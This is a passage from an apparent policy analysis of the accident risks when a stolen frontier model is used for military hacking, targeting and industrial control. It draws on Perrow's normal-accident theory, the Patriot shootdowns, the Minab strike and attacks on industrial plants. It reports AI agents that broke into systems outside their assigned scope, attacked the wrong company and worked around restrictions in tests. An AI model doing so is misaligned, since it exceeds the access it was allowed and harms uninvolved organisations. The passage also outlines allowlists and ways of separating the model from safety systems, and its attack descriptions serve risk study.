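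Even if the incidents were products of faulty tests, military operations would often reproduce the conditions that caused them. The prompts contained a false statement, some of the tasks had become impossible, and OpenAI's agents had unsolvable ones. In military operations, targets go offline, passwords stop working, and intelligence about who owns a network can be wrong. An agent would then face an impossible task with the internet open to it. Anthropic's July review found that agents had broken into real systems in only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but many of the other agents probably never reached the open internet. Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs where AISI had deliberately provided access.

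A state would also have reason to restrain its agents, since a malicious package on a public site can expose a secret operation, but it would first have to notice the problem. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either.

Clear limits are the most promising remedy. None of Anthropic's four prompts had specified which systems were in scope, and AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they must not do on the internet, as Pinsent Masons reported. The commander in the fuel example could name the division's delivery system as the only target, set an end date, and let the agent report failure without penalty. Because reminders lose their effect over time, the agent's software could repeat these limits before every action. It could also block connections to addresses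 outside an approved list, which would work even if the model had decided that an exception applied.

The approved list would slow the agent down, because the commander may not know in advance which computers hold the delivery schedules and is partly using the agent to find them. Someone would have to approve each new address, which could take minutes or hours, and the check would fail if that person did not recognise a neutral company's server. A unit that had stolen the model for its speed would be tempted to approve whole blocks of addresses at once.

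## Complex, tightly coupled weapons and command systems

An approved list of addresses is one part of a system that also contains models, ordinary software and people. Faults in these parts can combine to cause an accident that no single fault would have caused. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether a careful organisation can prevent such accidents. A military faces the same question when it connects a stolen model to its sensors, weapons and chain of command.

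### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He had studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators thought it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

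Perrow mostly blamed two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Tight coupling means that there is so little time or slack between steps that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can fix a timetable mistake days later. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought any such system would eventually have an accident, however carefully people ran it. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they happen often.

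Perrow's reason was that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. People running a complex system need freedom to investigate anything odd, but if the system is also tightly coupled, they need to carry out drilled responses at once. He doubted that an organisation could do both. Extra safeguards may not help either, because each adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system.

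Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, took a more hopeful view, which became known as high-reliability theory. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had far fewer accidents than expected given their dangers. Leaders there put safety first, people trained continually, and their duties overlapped so they caught one another's mistakes. Authority also moved to whoever could see the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor on deck can halt landings, so crews do seem to combine drill with local judgement.

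In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour high-reliability theory, since the military had money, discipline and no accidental nuclear explosion on its record. But Sagan found a long series of near misses. In October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

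One of Sagan's cases supports Perrow's doubts about safeguards. The US Air Force kept a bomber near its missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that commanders could tell whether the radar had broken down or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning from its near misses.

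Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins object that Perrow never gave a way to measure complexity or coupling, and that most disasters have simpler causes, such as managers who ignore warnings. Perrow accepted the second point for many famous accidents. His theory is therefore a poor guide to how often a thief's command system would fail, but it suggests where to look for problems. High-reliability theory gives little reason to expect a thief in a hurry to avoid accidents, because the organisations it describes built their habits over years.

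### One model in several jobs

Traditionally, an analyst reads the intelligence, a targeting officer proposes a strike, a lawyer reviews it, a planner writes the order and a commander approves it. This is slow, but each person may catch an error that the others missed. Software already combines several of these jobs. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines radar, satellite and other intelligence into one picture, finds the unit best placed to strike a target and generates attack plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven is made up of many components, but a stolen general-purpose model could do most of the same jobs by itself, including checking its own work.

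This would make the system more complex in Perrow's sense, because what the model writes in one job becomes its evidence in the next. If it summarises a report as "barracks, occupied", it may then propose the building as a target, write a legal review that cites the summary and find no disagreement between them. Joining the jobs would also tighten the coupling, since the model could finish all four in seconds. But it can also remove errors. Separate offices lose information between them, and a model that reads every database might find a warning that never reached the people who needed it.

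The larger danger is common-mode failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail from one shared cause. Suppose each of three checkers misses 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or about 0.01% of errors. Now suppose that 60% of each checker's misses come from a cause they all share, such as a gap in the same training data. That cause alone lets through 60% of 5%, which is 3%, and the remaining misses almost never coincide. Out of 10,000 errors, about 300 get past all three checkers instead of about one. For *n* checkers that each miss a share *m* of errors, with a fraction *s* of those misses shared, the share that gets through is roughly

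*sm* + ((1 − *s*)*m*)^*n*

More checkers shrink only the second term:

| Checkers | No misses shared | 10% of misses shared | 60% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% | 3.04% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 3.00% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 3.00% |

Three less accurate checkers can therefore catch more errors together than three more accurate ones. If the less accurate checkers each miss 10% of errors but share only a tenth of their misses, about 1.1% of errors get past all three, compared with 3% for the more accurate checkers, which share most of their misses.

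Independence is hard to achieve even when people try for it. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than chance would explain. Language models have a similar problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure measures something different from the 60% in the example, but it also shows that a second model is only a partly independent check on the first.

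### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found several contributing causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because it matched criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles worldwide. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and believed that they were the target.

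On 2 April another unit's Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander who was unsure about the radar track ordered the launchers brought to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and neither the order nor the setting alone would have made it fire.

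In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. The design suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units watching those flights, at least one misidentification was likely, even if such errors were very rare.

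The Patriot had been in service for years, and its crews had manuals and the manufacturer's support. A thief would have neither for a stolen model. But few of the model's first uses would be as tightly coupled as missile defence, where crews who wait for a second opinion can be hit.

### The flash crash and trading halts

Financial markets are also tightly coupled, and they had an accident on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several per cent and largely recovered within about half an hour. The two main market regulators traced the start to an investment firm that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's only rule was to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

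The trading programs all worked as their owners had designed them to. High-speed programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program sold faster as volume rose, although the higher volume did not mean that anyone wanted to keep the contracts. As prices fell, many other firms' programs stopped trading, and with few buyers left, some shares sold for a cent.

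The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return. Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares if their price moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced this with a rule that blocks trades at prices too far from a share's recent average and pauses trading if the price stays at the limit.

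The new safeguards could also interact badly. On 24 August 2015, they halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so halts in those shares made the fund harder to price. Pauses still work fairly well in markets because they stop everyone at once, whereas a pause in a war stops only the side that adopts it.

### Over-reliance on machine advice and the Minab strike

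People tend to check less when a machine is also checking. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Those without a warning aid noticed 97% of the key events. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed 59% of the same events when the aid gave no warning. The students had started to treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing was wrong.

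A model's stated confidence can also mislead people. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90%, according to a general's remarks to Defense One that Air Force Times repeated. An officer who rechecked only the low-confidence labels would have missed most of the errors.

Over-reliance may have contributed to the American strike on the school in Minab in February 2026. The school had been inside the perimeter of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

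The best-supported cause of the Minab school strike is old data. Just Security noted that a preliminary military inquiry reportedly blamed outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports as one of the investigators' central findings that an analyst had spotted changes at the site in 2019 but filed the note in a system that did not connect to the main database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency".

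Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike conflict. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and that Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both reports could be true if Maven recommended a site that people had added to the list years before.

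Bloomberg's September investigation drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter whose headline goes further than its evidence, the officials listed overreliance on AI alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and it did not. Something similar happened to the students with the warning aid. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The CNN and Bloomberg reports may concern different software or different staff, since CNN's sources describe people ignoring warnings and Bloomberg's describe people expecting a warning that never came.

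The military is known to have used AI heavily in the campaign, and according to credible reports, some staff relied on it to catch old data. Nobody has publicly established that a model chose the school or misread an image of it, or that a reviewer approved the strike on a model's advice. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but that person could still have relied too much on AI.

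Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a simple internet search would have found the school. That is plausible for a model with search tools and older images to compare. A model with only the picture may do no better than the analysts, because Claude Opus 5.5 usually marked this school as a target in Vals AI's test.

Minab fits Perrow's theory less well than the Patriot cases do. If the reports are right, officials bypassed specific warnings and had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. More careful management could have prevented this. The pace still made matters worse. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, though staff had prepared many of them long before. That was ten times what it could process before Maven, according to Just Security.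 Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the number of Maven users had grown fourfold, so at least three quarters of them were new to it.

The main concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September was the pace of AI military targeting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others. Their warning is consistent with the experiments on over-reliance, but a hearing does not measure how often officers approve targets without checking them.

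### Project Maven in Somalia

An earlier version of Maven offers something closer to a measurement. The Pentagon began using its image-recognition software in Somalia in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date:

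| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise from 1 in 7 strikes to more than 1 in 5 could easily be chance, because it is based on about nine strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second.

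Other changes could also explain both increases. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration dropped a requirement of near certainty that civilians would be unharmed and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also used more private contractors. It rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but the figures do not show that it caused harm either. Maven was meant partly to find more targets, so it may have contributed to the increase in strikes without making individual strikes less accurate.

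Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's detection was correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The detection did not show whether the people inside were enemies, so somebody still had to decide that. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

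### Remedies that a hurried thief could adopt

The quickest remedy is to limit the model's authority. A thief can let the model propose targets but withhold the password for the system that sends orders. This takes an afternoon to set up and loosens the coupling, because a person has to transfer each proposal to that system. It also slows operations, so commanders may drop the limit when a war goes badly.

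Pauses are practical when the target will still be there the next day, but they would help much less in missile defence or against moving targets. Twenty reviewers could spend ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours, and a state that can steal a frontier model can find that many reviewers. Software outside the model could also stop the process automatically, for example when the number of proposals suddenly jumps or an intelligence file is more than a year old. Such a stop should probably be hard to override, because in the Minab case officials reportedly bypassed the warnings they had.

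Truly separate models are hard to obtain. China, for instance, could use a domestic model to check a stolen American one, but the two could share many errors if the domestic model's developer had trained it on the American model's answers, as US agencies allege several Chinese companies have done. Different models can also make the same mistake if they use the same bad record, so the checking model needs its own evidence, such as a recent photograph.

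An American bill would apply this idea by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule would help catch targets that a model made up. It might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated database entry was itself a non-AI source. The bill also exempts missile defence, the kind of system that shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18. Central Command, by contrast, has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could catch old data if the software has newer evidence, but it could also give staff another reason to check less themselves.

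Skilled supervision takes the longest to build. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that putting a poorly trained person in charge of an automated weapon is not human control. Crews need long practice with a system to recognise when it is wrong. A thief could appoint supervisors on the first day, but they would have no experience of the stolen model's mistakes.

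## Unintended physical damage through industrial control and safety systems

A thief might use a stolen model as a hacking agent in an enemy's industrial plant, or to help run or defend the thief's own plants. In either case, a wrong command can break equipment before anyone has read it.

### From sensor to valve

In a tank that feeds water to a boiler, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with a target called the setpoint and adjusts the inlet valve. It repeats this many times a second without human involvement. Operators watch the level on a screen and can change the setpoint, while engineers use a separate workstation to rewrite the PLC's program. At an unstaffed site such as a wind farm, a similar device reports to a distant control centre and carries out the centre's commands.

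Dangerous plants also have a safety system with its own sensors, controllers and valves. It rarely acts, but if the boiler's pressure passes a fixed limit, it cuts off the fuel, whatever the PLC or the operators are doing. Engineers keep it separate from the control system so that one fault cannot disable both. Many plants also have protection that uses no software, such as a spring-loaded valve that releases steam when the pressure gets too high.

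An intruder who enters through a computer network sees addresses, files and numbers. A stored value of 72 could be a temperature, a level or a speed, and the intruder can change it without knowing what it does. For example, a controller might keep the level in a tank steady by matching the measured flow in to the flow out. An intruder who is only looking around changes a calibration figure by mistake, and the inflow meter now reads 1% low. The tank takes in 100 cubic metres an hour but releases only 99. If it has 50 cubic metres of spare room, it overflows after 50 hours, by which time the intruder may have left.

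Delays can also mislead an agent that checks its results too soon. A boiler needs treated water, but it can run on stored water for some time after treatment stops. An agent that switched off the treatment and checked a minute later would see the boiler running normally, conclude that its action had failed, and perhaps try something more drastic.

Even switching equipment off can do damage. Computer specialists are used to restarting a machine that misbehaves, and a steam turbine can usually stop safely. But a blast furnace contains molten iron, which solidifies if the furnace cools in the wrong way.

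### The arithmetic of a safety system

A broken safety device can look the same as a working one until it is needed. In December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London stuck, so the control room saw a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its lever in the working position. Petrol overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people in an accident that involved no attacker.

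Engineers find such hidden failures by testing. Let *λ* be the rate at which they occur and *T* the time between tests. The chance of a failure between two tests is about *λT*. On average it happens halfway through, so it stays hidden for half the interval. The share of time for which the system is unavailable is therefore

*U* ≈ *λT* / 2

With 2 undetected failures per million hours and a test once a year (8,760 hours), this gives

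*U* ≈ 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088

The system is out of action about 0.9% of the time, which puts it at safety integrity level 2. The formula assumes that the test finds every failure and that repairs take no time.

If the plant needs its safety system once in ten years on average, the yearly chance that it needs the system and does not have it is 0.1 × 0.0088, or about 0.09%. If somebody disables the system, the chance rises to about 10%, more than a hundred times as high. Even one week a year without the system would raise the chance from 0.09% to about 0.28%.

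These figures assume emergencies happen at random, but whoever controls the plant affects how often they occur. Suppose an error-prone model causes an average of one emergency a year instead of one every ten years. With the safety system working, the yearly chance of an unprotected emergency is still only about 0.9%. If the model can also switch off the safety system, the chance is about 63%. Keeping the model away from the safety system therefore protects the plant far more than making the model somewhat less error-prone.

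### Intended and unintended effects in four attacks

The best-documented attack on a safety system took place at a Saudi petrochemical refinery in August 2017. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), attackers used malware known as Triton to try to disable the system by reprogramming its controllers. A check of the code failed, so the system shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. Only some of the controllers had entered a failed safe state, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on the findings of FireEye, the security company that investigated.

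The intruders meant to take control of the safety system. FireEye thought they were preparing to cause physical damage and had stopped the plant by mistake, and Dark Reading's headline, *TRITON Attacker Disrupts ICS Operations, While Botching Attempt to Cause Physical Damage*, reflects the same view. The accidental shutdown revealed the intrusion. The intruders were probably not amateurs, since US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute over the attack.

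The attackers' mistake nearly went undetected. According to Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity programme, the plant had shut down in the same way a couple of months earlier, but its owners called in investigators only after the second shutdown. An unexplained shutdown looks like a technical fault, and if operators restart the plant without finding the cause, it may be running with damaged safety systems.

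The intent behind an attack on a German steel mill is much less clear. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described the attack briefly in *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* (2014). Attackers used deceptive emails to enter the mill's office network, then worked their way into the production network. Control components and whole installations began to fail, so staff could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The BSI did not say whether the attackers intended the damage.

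Lee, Assante and Conway (2014), in *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack*, judged the damage intentional, mainly because the BSI credited the attackers with detailed knowledge of industrial controls and production processes. But they also noted that nobody had published a motive, that this kind of intruder typically steals designs and trade secrets, and that the BSI was the only source. The pattern of failures could have come from saboteurs deliberately breaking one component after another, or from spies disturbing equipment they were trying to explore. If spies caused the damage, this is the clearest known case of hackers physically damaging a plant by accident.

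In May 2021, criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. As far as investigators could tell, the attack did not reach the pipeline's control system, but the company shut the pipeline down for fear that the malware would spread there, and did not restart it for five days. Petrol stations across the south-east ran dry, partly because of panic buying. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The group behind the ransomware then announced that it had wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. The claim was self-serving but plausible, because the fuel shortage brought the group no extra money and a great deal of police attention. The attack caused no physical damage, but it shows that an attacker who expects to affect only office computers can still stop a plant, because the owner may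 not know how far the attack has gone.

The attackers who struck Poland on 29 December 2025 clearly meant to cause destruction. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national cyber response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. At the farms, they ruined the devices that connect each site to the grid operator. The operator lost remote contact, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked a program that would have erased the organisation's data.

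A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to real harm. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers stopped its steam turbine and water treatment. Staff restored both so quickly that no customer lost heat or electricity. The company first blamed a contractor's engineers because they were working on site that day. Restoring the controllers from backups shortened the outage but erased their logs.

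Most of the unintended effects in Poland were failures to do damage. The farms' own automation kept working without the control centre, and the attackers could not connect to some motor drives at the smaller plant, probably because they had not studied it well enough. Their last step inside that plant was to open the control system's web page, most likely to see what they had achieved, so they seem to have been unsure of the result even after a week of reconnaissance.

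It is not known how the attackers expected the attack to affect the public. CERT Polska calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. A long loss of heating would have been more dangerous, because the attack came during snow and low temperatures. Identifying the attackers might help to settle their intent, but their identity is disputed. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence.

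### AI-assisted intruders

None of these accounts attributes the attack to AI, but intruders have since used commercial models to look for industrial targets. The clearest case involves a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations, using Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the stolen data. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly malicious scripts that the models wrote.

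In January, the intruder asked Claude to gather intelligence on the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial equipment and, without any hint from the intruder, identified it as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and made a large automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the control system.

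Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had intended to attack industrial equipment or knew much about it. The model identified the target and provided the background knowledge. Similarly, a military unit that wanted documents from a city government could find its agent trying to break into the waterworks' systems. The intruder was directing the model in this case, but a stolen copy might run with less supervision.

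In August 2026, five American agencies described a second campaign in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Hackers were using AI to write programs that passed for ordinary monitoring tools and could read and change the memory of a widely used family of controllers. The agencies judged that the hackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, a research centre at George Mason University, described the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

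Testing on live equipment can itself cause accidents. The agencies reported that the hackers had written data to controllers, possibly just to see whether they could. If the controller is running a chemical process at the time, the test changes that process. The hackers also targeted versions of the controllers built for safety functions. The agencies warned that AI greatly reduces the expertise such attacks require, so more of the people who try them will know little about the controllers or the plants.

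A laboratory test shows how this can go wrong. In September 2026, the security company Forescout described using AI to adapt an attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC) to work on another model. The researchers succeeded, but only with considerable work of their own, and the last stage alone cost more than $500 in AI fees. When they tried to take the attack further, they permanently disabled the device. In a plant, that would have suddenly left the equipment it ran without a controller. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the researchers still saw significant hurdles to such an attack working without human guidance.

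Models have improved quickly on simulated industrial targets. AISI built a practice network called "Cooling Tower", where the task is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview could not finish it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computers that came first. By May 2026, a newer version had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The network had no active defenders. Several stronger models have appeared since.

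Finishing such an exercise shows that a model can reach and operate the controls, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can foresee what a real plant will do next. A frontier model has learned from a great deal of text on chemical and electrical engineering, which gives it an advantage over most human hackers. It could warn its operators that a furnace needs a controlled shutdown, or that stopping a pump will cut off a boiler's water supply. A careful unit could use a stolen model to make its attacks more precise. But textbooks don't record that a particular valve sticks, or that half the plant is down for maintenance this week. The model would have to discover such facts from inside the plant, and a unit in a hurry may not give it the time.

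### Why damage is rare

In 2014, Lee and colleagues knew of only one other public case of a cyberattack physically damaging industrial equipment, the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. There have been few since. Dragos, which sells protection for industrial systems and so has little reason to play down the danger, wrote that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial equipment. It had also seen no real attackers with AI that could disrupt infrastructure on its own.

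An attacker has to defeat several kinds of protection to cause physical damage. Changing a setpoint may only set off an alarm. If the operators miss it, the safety system stops the process, and if that fails, a mechanical valve may still release the pressure. Staff can also turn a valve by hand. The attackers at the Saudi refinery had reached the safety system itself, but its own checks still shut the plant down. Despite the damage to its equipment, the German steel mill apparently had no casualties, which Lee and colleagues took as a sign of well-engineered physical safety systems.

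The most likely result of a clumsy attack is an unplanned shutdown, with some lost production and perhaps a few ruined controllers. A shutdown can still hurt people when the plant supplies heat in winter or power to a hospital. The risk is greater at plants that cannot quickly reach a safe state, such as the steel mill. It is also greater where safety controllers share hardware and a network with the ordinary controllers, because one intrusion could then reach both.

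### A stolen model in the owner's own plants

A state that let a stolen model run its own power grid or factories would have many advantages over an intruder, including the drawings, the maintenance records and engineers who know which valves stick. It could test the model on a simulator, then at one plant, and limit it to giving advice for a year before letting it control anything.

AI can control physical equipment well with the right safeguards. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in some of its data centres and reported energy savings of about 30%. The ordinary control system checked every instruction against the operators' limits, and the operators could take over at any time. But that was a small system trained on records from Google's own data centres. A stolen language model would be far more general and would have no information about a particular plant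 until somebody provided it.

A routine command from an authorised operator can disrupt a large network. In 2013, control networks for Austria's energy grids began to fail under a flood of messages. *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2014* tentatively traces the flood to a single command that a gas network operator in southern Germany sent while bringing equipment into service. The command reached the Austrian network, where some components had no rule for handling it and passed it round in an endless loop. Operators kept the grid stable only with great effort. The messages also overflowed the logs, so investigators could never fully establish the cause. A model that sent thousands of routine commands a day would have many more chances to trigger a fault like this.

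Using the model to defend the grid may be riskier than using it to save fuel, because a defender has to act fast and its main remedy is to disconnect systems. Colonial Pipeline's managers caused the fuel shortage by shutting down the pipeline as a precaution. At the small Polish plant, people there mistook an attack for a contractor's error, and a model could just as easily make the opposite mistake. Contractor errors are far more common than sabotage, so most of the model's alarms could be false.

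A false alarm at one plant would do little harm to a large grid. The danger grows when copies of the same model protect many plants and all react to the same odd message. Grid operators in continental Europe hold enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of about 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of three large power stations. If copies of the model disconnected five such stations within a few seconds, automatic equipment might have to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid.

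The owner's incentives could also weaken the safety system. Shutdowns cost money, and some prove unnecessary. Scoring a model on production could lead it to treat the safety system as an obstacle, and Claude models have worked around restrictions in tests when they could not otherwise finish a task. Engineers can prevent this by not connecting the model to the safety system. They can also program the PLCs to reject any setpoint outside a safe range and to limit how quickly a setpoint can change. These measures do not depend on the model being trustworthy, and most are ordinary engineering practice.

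Such protection works only while people leave it in place. The safety controllers at the Saudi refinery had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A state that wanted its model to diagnose faults across a whole plant would also find it convenient to connect the safety system to the model. Operators also need regular practice at running the plant by hand, and they will get less of it the longer the model runs the plant well.

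## Malicious code that spreads beyond its target

Malicious code can spread far beyond its target because ministries, hospitals and factories around the world run the same operating systems and programs. A bad command in one power station, by contrast, mostly harms that station.

Hackers can harm bystanders with code that copies itself too widely. A worm is a program that breaks into a computer and installs a copy of itself, which then looks for more computers to infect. Its creators may not know where the copies will go.

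Hackers can also attack a supplier that the target shares with other customers. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The malicious code did not copy itself, but the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines that relied on the same network. The package that Mythos 5 published could have spread in a similar way, since anyone could install it from the public repository.

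The operator can pick the wrong target, as Claude Opus 4.7 did when it broke into a company whose name was similar to the intended target's. Each such mistake harms one organisation. An attack on a supplier can harm all of its customers. The attacker can estimate their number beforehand, but it is much harder to estimate how many organisations a worm will harm.

### The arithmetic of spread

Let *R* be the average number of other machines that each infected machine infects. The first machine infects *R* others, those infect *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total is

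1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

This comes to 5 machines at *R* = 0.8, 20 at *R* = 0.95 and 100 at *R* = 0.99, so when *R* is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the total. If *R* is above 1, each generation is larger than the last, and the outbreak may continue until it runs out of vulnerable machines or people patch and disconnect them. At *R* = 2, the twentieth generation alone would contain about a million machines.

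These totals are averages, and single outbreaks vary widely. If infections happen at random with *R* = 0.95, nearly four outbreaks in ten never leave the first machine, but about one in 25 reaches at least 100 machines. A few test releases that died out quickly would therefore be weak evidence that later outbreaks will stay small.

*R* also depends on the network. If a worm tries 40 machines from each one it infects, its *R* is 0.8 when 2% of those machines are vulnerable and 2 when 5% are. A team could therefore measure an *R* below 1 on its practice network, then release the same code into a network where *R* is above 1 and the worm keeps spreading.

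### The Morris worm

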